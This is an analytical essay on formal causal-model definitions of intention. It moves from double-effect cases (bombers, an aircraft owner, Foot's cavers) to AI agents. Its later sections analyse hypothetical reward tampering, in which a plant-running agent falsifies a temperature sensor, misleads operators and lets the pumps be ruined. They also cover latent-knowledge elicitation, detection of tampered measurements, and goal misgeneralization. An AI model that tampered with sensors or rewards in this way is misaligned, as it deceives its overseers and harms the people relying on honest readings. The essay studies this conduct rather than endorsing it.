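U(π̂, *Y* fixed in *W*) ≥ U(π),

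and no smaller choice of *Y* or *W* would do.

Ward and colleagues restrict the guarantee to certain settings because they find a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second stage. They describe a recommendation algorithm that earns utility when a user watches what it shows. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the algorithm but one it cannot influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended value to be the best one possible, so under their definition the algorithm would intend the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the user to watch only in settings where its choice determines whether the user watches. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

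This repair concerns chance, but the closeness problem arises even without chance. If there is only one setting and the agent chooses a single action, Ward and colleagues' condition is the same as the first stage of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Both require that the set contain nothing superfluous, which is the formal counterpart of describing the strictly intended effect. This requirement excludes Sibella's death because Louis's plan doesn't need it. It likewise excludes any part of a harm that the agent's plan doesn't need, if the model represents that part separately.

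The modeller also has some freedom in choosing the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist, Daniel, who values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and either costs him 1 in overheads. He chooses the first, which is worth 8. If 5 schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9, so when the reference set contains all his alternatives, he intends to support only the schools. When it contains only doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools gives him 5 and guaranteeing the clinics gives him 4. He needs both guarantees to reach 8, so he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer this second answer, and suggest that the reference set should often contain a default action or what society regards as the moral choice. The bombers and the aircraft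 owner below each have only one alternative, so the choice of reference set cannot explain the results in their cases.

### The bomb on the aircraft

Ashton tests the first two definitions on an example that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, used to explain oblique intent. The owner of an aircraft can plant a bomb on it or go shopping. If he plants the bomb, the aircraft explodes in mid-air, the insurer pays him, and everyone on board dies. He says he wanted only the money. Ashton gives the payout a value of 100, the shopping trip a value of 1, and the deaths a negative value, k. Planting the bomb is therefore worth 100 + k, which is more than the shopping trip only if k is above −99.

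To apply the guarantee form, we suppose that the owner goes shopping. We then set one variable at a time to the value it would have had if he had planted the bomb.

| What is guaranteed | Value of going shopping | At least 100 + k? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No |
| The payout | 101 | Yes |
| The explosion | 101 + k | Yes |
| The bomb's being on the aircraft | 101 + k | Yes |
| The deaths | 1 + k | No |

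Guaranteed deaths give him no reason to stay away from the airport, because dead passengers do not make the insurer pay. Guaranteeing both the deaths and the payout makes shopping worth 101 + k, which is enough to keep him away, but guaranteeing the payout alone was already enough. The deaths are superfluous, so he does not intend them. The removal form gives the same result, because if nobody could die, planting the bomb would be worth 100 and he would still plant it.

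The size of k makes no difference, because it cancels when we compare 1 + k with 100 + k. An owner haunted by the deaths and one who never thought about them would both pass. Lawyers expect this result for direct intent. They instead convict the owner of murder on the basis of oblique intent, which Ashton goes on to define formally.

Whether the owner intends the explosion is less settled. Ashton lists it among the things the owner intends to affect, along with the payout and the placing of the bomb. But he adds in a footnote that one could read the definition as including only the payout, depending on how one defines the utilities. The calculation above assumes that a payout without an explosion would be worth the full 100. Ashton asks whether the agent should get any utility from that situation, which is impossible in the story. If a payout were worth nothing without an explosion, guaranteeing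 the payout alone would not be enough, and the owner would also intend the explosion. Yet Ashton suspects that the owner would be happy to be paid for an intact aircraft. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the modeller has to assign a utility to such situations, and the answer may depend on that utility.

The law treats necessary steps more simply. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. If the explosion is likewise a means, the owner directly intends to blow up an aircraft with people inside it but does not directly intend their deaths, which is an excuse similar to that of Foot's cavers.

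The two forms give different results if the owner hates the passengers, so that k is +5 and planting the bomb is worth 105. Going shopping is worth 101 with the payout guaranteed, 6 with the deaths guaranteed, and 106 with both. Shopping is better than planting the bomb only when both are guaranteed, so under the form that guarantees outcomes, he intends both. Under Ashton's version of the removal form, he does not intend the deaths, because he would still plant the bomb for the money if nobody could die. Kamm avoided this error by asking about an agent's reasons instead of its choices. Ashton raises a similar problem about an owner with two insurance policies. The owner would plant the bomb for either payout alone, so a test that removes one payout at a time implies that he does not intend to collect on either policy.

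### One bomber, three models

The owner's excuse depended on representing the explosion and the deaths by separate variables, which seems reasonable because people have survived explosions. In Bennett's version of terror bombing, it is much less clear what should be separate from what. Suppose that the enemy's surrender is worth 10 to the bomber, the civilian deaths are worth −3, and a day at home is worth 1. If he bombs, the civilians die and the enemy surrenders, so bombing is worth 7. These invented numbers stay the same in each of the following models:

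- **Chain.** The bombs cause the deaths, the deaths make people look dead, and the appearance causes the surrender.
- **Fork.** The bombs cause the deaths and, separately, make people look dead. Only the appearance causes the surrender.
- **Single variable.** The bombs cause one thing, "the civilians are dead and look it", which causes the surrender.

| Model | He stays at home and the deaths are guaranteed | He bombs and the deaths are prevented | Does he intend the deaths? |
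|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 | 0 | Yes |
| Fork | −3 + 1 = −2 | 10 | No |
| Single variable | 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 | 0 | Yes |

Under the guarantee form, we compare the first column of numbers with the 7 he gets from bombing. In the chain and in the single-variable model, guaranteed deaths would bring about the surrender even if he stayed at home, so he would do better to stay there. In the fork, they would not bring about anything he wants. Guaranteeing the appearance alone makes staying at home worth 11, which is already more than 7. Guaranteeing the deaths as well would make it worth 8, but they are superfluous, so we can't include them this way.

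Under the removal form, we compare the second column of numbers with the 1 he gets from staying at home. He loses his reason to bomb in the chain and in the single-variable model, but keeps it in the fork. The two forms agree in all three models, so switching from one to the other would not help.

Ward and colleagues also give a test that uses only the diagram, without numbers. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In the fork, the deaths meet this condition because the bomber dislikes them, so they affect his utility. If he were indifferent to them, there would be no such path, and the diagram alone would show that he does not intend them. In the chain, the path runs through the deaths to the surrender whatever he feels about them. For an indifferent bomber, the result therefore depends on whether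 the diagram includes an arrow from the deaths to the appearance of death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same thing in the loop version of the trolley problem. The side track rejoins the main track before the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the hit causes both his death and the rescue. An agent who pulls the lever then intends to hit him but does not intend to kill him. If the model has a variable for his death but none for the hit, the death itself stops the trolley, and the agent intends it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention is "very much model dependent" and that the choice of variables can affect it.

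The choice of variables can also leave out of an agent's intentions something that she plainly wants. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each and the effort of studying takes away 1, so studying is worth 19. Not studying is worth 20 if we guarantee the grades, because the job follows, but only 10 if we guarantee just the job. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to make not studying the better choice, so under the definition the job is superfluous and she does not intend to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner correct this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that makes good grades worth having. We must then guarantee both the accomplishment and the job to make not studying better, so she intends to get the job as well. The amended model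 is sensible, but it seems that they had to know what she intended before they could tell that the first model was inadequate.

### Rules for choosing variables

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that once a modeller has chosen the variables of a causal model, the facts determine which equations, and therefore which arrows, are right. This is because the equations describe what would happen if someone intervened. They regard the choice of variables as partly subjective, writing that "nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables".

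This matters for the chain and the fork, which have the same list of variables but different equations. The chain is correct if preventing the deaths means that everyone walks away unhurt, and the fork is correct if it means that people only look dead until the war ends. So in the chain, the variable for the deaths covers everything that happens to a body when a person dies, but in the fork it covers only the fact that the body will never work again, which the enemy can't see before surrendering.

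Halpern and Hitchcock suggest several rules for choosing variables when modeling whether one event caused another, though they do not discuss intention. One rule is that a model must contain enough variables to draw the distinction in dispute. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws count as causes. To show that only Suzy's throw was a cause, the model needs variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, anyone who claims that the bomber intends to disable people but not to kill them needs a model that separates the two. The rule gives the bomber's lawyer a reason to ask for more variables, but it doesn't show that the prosecutor must accept them.

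Halpern and Hitchcock also propose checking whether the verdict settles as the modeller adds variables. If it keeps changing, a lawyer can fairly object to relying on any one model in the series. If it stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. In the single-variable model of the bomber case, the bomber intends the deaths. Suppose we replace the variable for the harm with two, one for whether the bodies stop working until the surrender and one for whether they fail to work afterwards. He now intends only the first. Adding further detail would not reverse this, because his plan would still not need the bodies to stay broken. If the rule carries over from causation to intention, it supports the conclusion that Bennett reached and thought absurd.

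A modeller can also add the same detail by giving one variable more values. Halpern and Hitchcock do this for a door that opens only if someone pushes it hard and an alarm that goes off at any push, where the variable for the push needs three values: none, normal and hard. We can likewise describe the civilians with one variable whose values are "unharmed", "disabled until the surrender" and "dead". Either of the last two would make the enemy surrender, but bombing can produce only death. If we guarantee that the variable takes the value "dead", staying at home is worth 8, so the bomber intends to affect this variable. Since death is the only value he thinks bombing could produce, he also intends to bring about death. The model with two variables also represents temporary disablement as a possibility, but it yields the opposite result.

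The removal form gives no clear answer here, because Ashton's instruction to forbid the value "dead" doesn't determine which of the other two values to assume. The tester again has to decide how the civilians survive.

The rule that seems most relevant to closeness is that a causal model should not contain logically related variables. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, Martha says "hello" loudly. The model should not use separate variables for whether she says "hello" and whether she says it loudly, because nobody could set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". A causal model is supposed to give the result of every combination of interventions, and this combination is meaningless. Each variable should therefore be independently settable, meaning that an intervention could give it any of its values regardless of the values of the others.

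This rule excludes some bad models of the bomber. A model can't have one variable for whether the bodies stop working and another for whether the people die, if dying includes the body's ceasing to work. But the rule allows both a model with a single variable for death and a model with separate variables for whether the bodies work before and after the surrender, since a body could fail to work in either period and still work in the other. The bomber intends the deaths in the first of these models but not in the second.

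Foot's caver case raises a different difficulty. To state the cavers' excuse in a causal model, we need one variable for the man being blown to pieces and another for his death. If it is logically impossible for a person in small pieces to be alive, no intervention could set the first to "yes" and the second to "no". A modeller who follows the rule must leave out one of the variables.

Suppose we use the bomber's numbers again, with 10 for escaping, −3 for what happens to the man, and 1 for not having to light the fuse. Lighting the fuse is then worth 7. If we drop the variable for death, the dynamite blows the man to pieces and this clears the passage. If his being blown to pieces were guaranteed, leaving the fuse alone would be worth 8, which is more than 7, so the cavers intend to blow him to pieces. Whether they therefore intend to kill him depends on what we call the variable, which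 the equations don't settle. If we instead drop the variable for being blown to pieces, the dynamite causes the man's death and separately clears the passage, since a dead man would block it just as well as a living one. If his death were guaranteed, leaving the fuse alone would be worth only −2, so the cavers do not intend his death. The rule prevents us from stating the excuse that Foot found ridiculous, but it doesn't determine whether the cavers intend to kill the man.

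The rule still lets us state the surgeon's excuse. Roughley points out that crushing a skull does not entail killing anyone, which implies that the crushing and the death can be set independently. A model may therefore contain both, and the surgeon then intends the crushing but not the death. So the rule leaves Hart's conclusion about the surgeon untouched but rules out discussing the cavers' version of it, although Foot offered the cavers to show what was wrong with that kind of reasoning.

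It can also be hard to tell when the rule applies. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a train that can reach a station by a left or a right track. They consider variables for whether the train takes each track "arguably not independent", since it can't be on both at once. They recommend using variables for whether each track is blocked instead, which works because the train's arrival depends on the blockages. For a harm and something very close to it, there is no neutral replacement, because the parties disagree about which of the two matters to the plan.

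Halpern and Hitchcock offer their rules as grounds for defending and criticising models, as a lawyer might need to do in court. They do not claim that the rules will usually single out one model. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) likewise describes the choice of variables as a powerful tool that people can abuse, and notes that a story often doesn't make explicit which variables to use. A company that wanted to clear its AI agent of intending some harm might choose variables for that purpose.

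### Using the agent's own variables

One way to take the choice away from the modeller is to use the distinctions the agent itself makes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest something like this for the loop. They say the model without a separate variable for the hit is appropriate if the person at the lever can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. Ward and colleagues' main definition similarly treats the causal model as a description of the agent's beliefs.

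This works well where an agent doesn't know that two things are the same. Ward and colleagues discuss an old example in which a man, also called Louis, is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis thinks the pedestrian and his uncle are two people, so his model has a variable for each. In that model, killing the pedestrian doesn't advance his plan, so he does not intend it. A model drawn by someone who knew the truth would have one variable for both, and would wrongly imply that Louis had carried out his plan.

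But in the bomber's case, this approach has the same problem as Harman's suggestion that we should not attribute to people distinctions they have never drawn. Suppose two AI agents with the same values perform the same harmful action. The first has a single variable for the harm and the thing close to it, while the second has learned that the two do not always occur together. On this approach, only the first agent intends the harm. Further training that gave an agent a more detailed picture of the world could then turn an intended harm into a side effect without changing anything the agent did. It seems wrong to clear an agent of intending harm because it understands more exactly what it is doing to its victims.

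It can also be hard to find out which variables an agent uses. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Ashton thinks intent is easier to find in algorithms because one can inspect them. But he adds that some may never explicitly predict the results of their actions, as with model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns which actions bring reward without learning a model of its environment. Such an agent may have no variable that represents the harm.

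Ward and colleagues' behavioural version of the test does not require observers to look inside the agent. But it assumes that the observers and the agent share a causal model of the environment. The observers also still have to decide whether the harm and the outcome closely related to it are one variable or two before they can fix one and watch what the agent does.

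## Reward tampering and sensor corruption as cases of close harm

An AI agent that corrupts a sensor can harm the people who rely on it by misleading them with a false reading, and it may also allow damage that they would have prevented if they had known the facts. Under the counterfactual test, the damage is clearly a side effect, but whether the agent intended the false reading depends on how we draw the causal model.

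Suppose an agent runs a plant that is overheating. The agent gets a reward of 10 if the temperature reading is normal at the end of the shift. Repairing the cooling system reduces its reward by 4, and altering the sensor so that it always shows a normal temperature reduces it by 1. If the agent does nothing, the reading stays high, the operators shut the plant down, and the agent gets nothing. So the agent gets 9 for altering the sensor, 6 for repairing the cooling system and 0 for doing nothing. It alters the sensor. The operators see a normal reading and leave the plant running, and the heat slowly ruins the pumps without anyone noticing. The agent foresaw all of this and doesn't care about the pumps either way.

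For the guarantee form, the figure to match is the 9 that the agent gets from altering the sensor.

| What is guaranteed | Doing nothing | Repairing | Is either at least 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | No |
| The normal reading | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| The damage to the pumps | 0 | 6 | No |
| The falsity of the reading, worked out from the reading and the temperature | 0 | 6 | No |
| The falsification of the sensor, as a cause of the reading | 10 | 6 | Yes |

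The agent intends the normal reading, because it would do better by not acting if the reading were going to be normal anyway. It does not intend the damage, because ruining the pumps does not help produce that reading. The removal form of the test gives the same result, since altering the sensor would still be worth 9 if a backup system protected the pumps from the heat.

This part of the example is like the strategic bomber's raid. The damage to the pumps is a separate, later event, and we can imagine it not happening while the agent still gets everything it wanted. We may still blame the agent severely for letting the damage happen, but it is hard to argue that the agent was trying to ruin the pumps.

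### Why the false reading is closer

The last two rows of the table both represent what most people would call falsifying the reading, and they give opposite answers.

In the first of these models, the reading is false if it is "normal" while the plant is hot. Falsity therefore depends on the reading and the temperature, but the agent's reward doesn't depend on falsity. Fixing the falsity variable changes nothing, so by this test the agent does not intend the reading to be false. However, the model breaks Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against logically related variables, because no intervention could make a high reading of a hot plant false. A modeller who follows the rule has to drop the falsity variable, and then the test can't be used to check whether the agent intends the falsity.

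In the other model, a variable for the sensor's state comes before the reading. The agent's action falsifies the sensor, which then produces the normal reading. If someone else were certain to falsify the sensor, the agent could do nothing and collect 10, so it intends the falsification as a means. This model is sound, since a sensor can be stuck or working at any temperature. But the equations would be the same if we called the variable "the sensor is stuck at normal", and a sensor stuck at normal gives true readings while the plant is cool. The agent certainly intends the sensor to be stuck. Calling this falsification adds that the plant is hot, which the agent knows but does not need.

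The same difficulty arises if we try to remove the falsity of the reading. Suppose the agent alters the sensor and the reading turns out to be true. This could happen because the plant cools down by itself, in which case the agent still gets its 9 and has as much reason to act as before. It could also happen because the alteration fails and the sensor keeps showing the heat. Altering the sensor is then worth −1, and the agent would repair the plant instead. The answer from the removal form therefore depends on which case the tester chooses.

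Bennett's rule of changing only the effect and its consequences works for the damage but not for the false reading, because a normal reading is false if the plant is still hot. In this sense, the false reading is closer to the agent's aim than the damage, which is a further event that nearly always follows. The reading's falsity consists of the normal reading, which the agent wants, together with the fact that the plant was already hot before the agent acted.

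The agent would not have touched the sensor if the plant had been cool from the start, but this shows only that it acted because the plant was hot, as Kamm's commander bombs because the deaths will occur. The agent has no use for the heat, which created its problem.

The operators' false belief works in much the same way. In the original example, the agent is rewarded for the reading, so the operators' beliefs don't matter to it. Suppose instead that it gets 10 if the operators report that the plant is running normally. If they were guaranteed to believe this, the agent would get 10 for doing nothing, so it now intends them to believe it. But it still doesn't need their belief to be false, since it would get the same reward if the plant had cooled and they were right.

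If it were a good excuse to say that one wanted the belief but not its falsity, hardly anyone would intend to deceive. A man who sells a car with a cracked engine block and says it is sound wants the buyer to believe him, and he would be delighted if the engine were sound. We would still say that he lied and meant to deceive the buyer. Under the removal form of the test, he did not intend to deceive if we remove the deception by imagining that the engine is sound, but he did if we remove it by imagining that the buyer sees the crack.

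### What counts as tampering

Research on reward tampering has mostly used models in which the agent intends to tamper. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information it receives, such as by altering the plant's sensor. If the agent instead rewrote the reward program so that it gave a reward of 10 for any reading, the temperature reading would stay high and the operators would still shut the plant down in time to save the pumps. The false record would be the agent's score, which would mislead anyone who used it to judge how well the agent runs plants.

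*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) treats falsifying a report and hiding an observation as two instances of tampering with the input. An agent that unplugged the plant's sensor while the display kept showing the last normal value would be hiding an observation. It would never write a false number, but its plan would have the same requirements as the original plan.

In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of input tampering, a path runs from the agent's action to a variable for how observations depend on the facts, then to the observation, and then to the reward. Because that variable lies on the path to the reward, tampering may be an instrumental goal, something the agent pursues as a means. Like Ward and colleagues' path test, the diagram can rule out such a goal but can't show that the agent has one. Whether it does depends on the numbers, as in the plant example.

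Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward for the diamonds its camera shows in a goal area. It can get more reward by taping pictures of diamonds to the lens than by fetching real ones. The designers expect the relation between observations and facts to vary somewhat, since the view changes whenever the agent turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that an agent tampers with its input when it changes this relation "beyond its intended range of variation". They add that the relation must be with the features that matter for the task, because a camera with a picture taped to its lens still accurately shows what is in front of it.

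Suppose the agent at the plant holds a bag of ice against the reactor's temperature sensor. The sensor still works, and it gives the correct temperature of the ice. To call this tampering, we have to specify that the sensor was meant to measure the reactor and that bags of ice were outside the conditions the designers had in mind. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about the reward function. A list of states, actions and rewards doesn't show whether an agent has tampered, because it doesn't show which part of the world is the reward function or under what conditions the designers meant it to work.

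An agent that tampers with a sensor by cooling it doesn't have to include the designers' intentions in its plan, because they don't affect whether the sensor will be cold. It can therefore intend every physical step of the tampering without intending to tamper. Everitt and colleagues developed their theory to find out when an agent has an incentive to interfere, so that designers could remove the incentive. The distinction between intending the steps and intending to tamper doesn't undermine the theory, because that purpose only requires knowing that the sensor lies on the path to the reward. The distinction matters only if someone also claims that the agent intended the harm.

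### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known discussion of the idea that an AI system might know that a reading is false when the people watching it do not. It describes a building full of machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it for them. The system predicts what the camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted picture people would like best. Some sequences stop the thief, but others end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a camera that no longer shows the room.

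The system chooses plans by the picture it predicts the camera will show, so it has no reason to prefer a plan that keeps the diamond to one that produces the same picture without it. Under the guarantee form, it intends the picture. But to predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the system must in some way have taken the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, and they ask how to train the system to report it.

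If the agent in the plant reported honestly, it would say that the plant is hot. That report would be extremely useful to the operators, and it would prove that the agent foresaw the false reading, which matters for oblique intent. It would not show that the agent acted in order to make the reading false. Christiano and colleagues were not trying to show this, and they consider it an advantage that their questions are about the outside world rather than what the AI is "trying" to do.

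Getting honest reports is hard because people can only check the answers in simple cases. Christiano and colleagues imagine training a reporter on scenes where a person can see exactly what happened. This training could produce a reporter that translates the system's knowledge into human terms, or one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both would give the same answers throughout training, because the person is right about all of those scenes. Their answers differ when the tampering is too clever for a person to spot, because the reporter that predicts human beliefs then reports that the diamond is safe.

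*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this worry as a theorem. In its setting, developers can observe only some variables and can base the agent's reward only on those. In one example, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned to predict the engineer's opinion. It would then approve code with faults that the engineer would miss.

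They prove that this can happen whenever the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong somewhere outside it, provided that the training method doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another. So correct feedback on behaviour isn't enough to guarantee honesty. Real training methods do favour some agents, however, and a method that took account of an agent's internal workings might favour the honest ones. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn their pattern, every fully capable agent imitates the evaluator, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward than honesty.

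Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. They ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about something its model of the world doesn't include. The closeness problem makes this a practical question, because an agent may have variables for the reading and the temperature but none for whether the reading is false.

Roger and colleagues studied cases with several measurements. When every measurement indicates success, they call the example a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it didn't. In one of their datasets, each example is a short computer program in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault. Three checks then test for the diamond by its shine, hardness and name. In a fake positive, the diamond is gone, but a hard rock in its place passes the hardness check and the program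 has overwritten the other two checks. They also mention the worry that an AI at a power plant might hack the electricity meters instead of generating electricity.

Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to tell fake positives from real ones. A failed attempt at tampering may leave the measurements inconsistent, as when someone hacks only one of two cameras. When the measurements do agree, they may agree for an unusual reason. A plant's thermometer and pressure gauge both look normal when the plant is cool, but after tampering they look normal because the agent adjusted each one. Detection methods based on these ideas beat simple baselines on most of their datasets but left plenty of room for improvement. Roger and colleagues built the discrepancies by hand and did not train an AI to tamper, so the results are little evidence of how the methods would perform against an agent that is trying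 to avoid detection.

Adding sensors can also change what an agent does. Suppose the agent in the plant gets its reward of 10 only if five sensors all show normal, and altering each one reduces its payoff by 1. Tampering is then worth 5 and repairing is still worth 6, so the agent repairs the plant. With four sensors, the two options would be equally good. Under the test, an agent that does tamper intends a consistent set of normal readings, however many sensors there are, and is indifferent to whether they are true.

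### What the agent learned to want

The example so far stipulates that the agent values a normal reading at 10, just as Bennett could stipulate that the bomber wants to end the war. Nobody can stipulate a trained agent's goal. The designers choose only the rewards, and what the agent is trying to achieve after training, if anything, is a separate question.

Suppose that during training the sensor sat in a sealed box, and the agent could either repair the plant or do nothing. Compare an agent that values a normal reading at 10 with one that values a plant running at a safe temperature at 10.

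| What the agent values | Repairing | Doing nothing | Altering the sensor (impossible in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal reading | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| A plant running at a safe temperature | 6 | 0 | −1 |

Both agents repair the plant every time and earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals make the same behaviour best in every training situation. They prove that a training method with no preference among capable agents may then produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Taking the box off the sensor creates such a situation.

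Researchers have seen simpler versions of this. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, went to a yellow gem instead of a red line. Its training was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow objects.

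Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze to study the choice between line and gem. They concluded that the agents found their target through one particular colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with a different random seed, the number that sets the chance events in a training run, could change which object an agent preferred.

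An agent may have a fairly definite goal even if its training never separated the proxy from the fact. In the colour experiments, something other than the rewards, such as the random seed, determined what the agents would pursue. An agent that finds its target through a colour channel has learned something fairly definite, even though its designers didn't choose it and couldn't have predicted it from the rewards. Similarly, the rewards used in the plant cannot alone have fixed whether the agent would aim at the reading or the temperature, but training may still have left it with a firm disposition towards one of them.

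A stronger possibility is that nothing about the agent makes one description of its goal correct. Suppose an internal signal in the plant's agent rises whenever the plant overheats and leads the agent to make repairs. In training, the signal rose with both the temperature and the sensor reading. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the syntactic properties of goal representations from their semantic ones, roughly their form from what they are about. Researchers who knew every detail of the signal's form might still disagree about whether it represents the temperature or the reading.

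Some philosophers think that what a representation is about depends on its purpose. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists several possible sources of an AI system's purpose: the role its designers had in mind, whatever counts as survival for the system, or the goals of the humans and the AI taken together. The signal in the plant is presumably about the temperature if its purpose comes from the designers, but it could be about the reading if its purpose comes from survival, because the readings kept the agent in use. The book leaves open which source is the right one, and the counterfactual test can't settle the question because it starts from an agent whose values we already know.

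Humans can have unsettled aims too. Harman's bomber had never distinguished between disabling people and killing them. But someone can ask him which he wants, and he can then think about it. Asking a trained agent is less informative if its answers come from the same sort of training. If it learned to answer questions about its goals in situations where the reading and the temperature always agreed, "I want to keep the plant cool" would have earned the same approval whether it was pursuing a low reading or a low temperature.

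### Separating the reading from the temperature

A natural reply is that we can take the box off the sensor and see what the agent does, without asking it or interpreting its signals. If it alters the sensor, it wanted the reading, and if it keeps making repairs, it wanted a cool plant.

Ward and colleagues apply this approach to a video game called CoinRun, in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When experimenters put the coin right in front of an agent trained on such levels, it still carried on to the end. Because its behaviour did not change, Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course, so they conclude that it had intended to get the coin.

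This reply has considerable merit. If the agent learns nothing between the end of training and the trial, it already had the disposition to alter the sensor, just as a fuse has a breaking point before anyone overloads it. Anyone who insists that the agent's goal is still unsettled after it has altered a hundred sensors needs to explain what a goal could be beyond that disposition.

But an agent's behaviour in one case that separates the reading from the temperature may not show what it would do in others. An agent might leave the sensor alone and still write a false number in the log, or it might refuse to touch the sensor in the plants it knows and alter it in a new one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that, outside their training conditions, some agents behaved quite unlike others that had been trained in the same way with a different random seed. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential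 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 new environments. It treats predicting such behaviour from an agent's training as a separate problem. If an agent pursues the reading in some conditions and the temperature in others, reporting that pattern may be more accurate than assigning the agent a single goal.

Developers could also separate the reading from the temperature during training, as the CoinRun researchers separated the coin from the end of the level. The more often they moved the coin, the less often agents ignored it and ran to the end. This worked because the researchers could always see where the coin was. To do the same for the plant, developers would need another way to know the temperature, so that they could reward the agent correctly when the reading was false. They can arrange this for simple kinds of tampering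 that they understand, but they can't give the correct reward when the tampering would fool them, and those are the cases in which they most need to know what the agent is after.

Even a perfect set of trials would not solve the closeness problem. Suppose we establish beyond doubt that the agent wants a normal reading and is indifferent to the temperature. Now suppose repairing the plant reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5 instead of 4. Repairing is then worth 9.5 and altering the sensor is worth 9, so the agent repairs the plant. This small change is enough to make it produce a true reading because it never wanted a false one for its own sake. Only an agent that valued the falsehood itself would still alter the sensor, and there is no reason to expect many such agents.

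When the repair carries only a small penalty, the agent makes it and intends the plant to be cool. If the plant were guaranteed to be cool, doing nothing would be worth 10, more than the 9.5 from repairing, so the cool plant is one of the agent's means to a normal reading. When the repair carries its original, larger penalty, the same agent with the same values tampers with the sensor. If we compute falsity from the reading and the temperature, the agent does not intend the reading to be false, and the false reading is only a side effect.

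## What happens when the test is run on real systems

Unlike with the invented agent in the plant, someone testing a real system has only its behaviour and what it writes about its reasons as evidence. In 2024, Ward and colleagues tested game-playing agents and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 using their behavioural version of the guarantee form, which counts an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it changes what the agent does.

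The CoinRun agents were the easier case. Only one of them changed course when the coin was moved. In principle, Ward and colleagues should also have fixed every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, because an agent might want the coin only together with something else. They call this infeasible. The trial shows that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for the agent that ignored it to take its route. That agent may have been heading for the end of the level, for example, or just moving to the right.

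To test GPT-4, Ward and colleagues wrote a short message, read the reply, and added words to the message saying that an outcome was guaranteed. In one trial, a user who fears they are having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

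In another trial, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. The apple control shows that GPT-4 was not reacting to just any fruit. GPT-4 could also have written the word itself, so it was probably aiming for more than having the word appear in the conversation.

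The heart attack trial leaves more room for doubt. If an ambulance is on its way, someone has already called for help, the user is safer, and advice about aspirin can no longer delay the call. GPT-4 might have been responding to any of these facts. There is no need to separate them here, because all three are good for the user, but a tester who suspected a harmful aim would need to work out which one mattered.

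Ward and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations. They assumed that GPT-4 had changed its policy whenever the meaning of its reply changed, although they knew that replies can depend on small details of a prompt. They report no error rates and did not test the method on systems whose intentions they already knew, so we can't tell from these trials how often it detects an intention that isn't there or misses a real one.

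### When the added sentence changes the goal

One of the GPT-4 trials seems to give the wrong answer. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text with instructions for making an explosive into English, and it does. The user then repeats the request but names the explosive and says they already know how to make it, and GPT-4 refuses. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed when the tester guaranteed that the user had this knowledge, the definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make the explosive.

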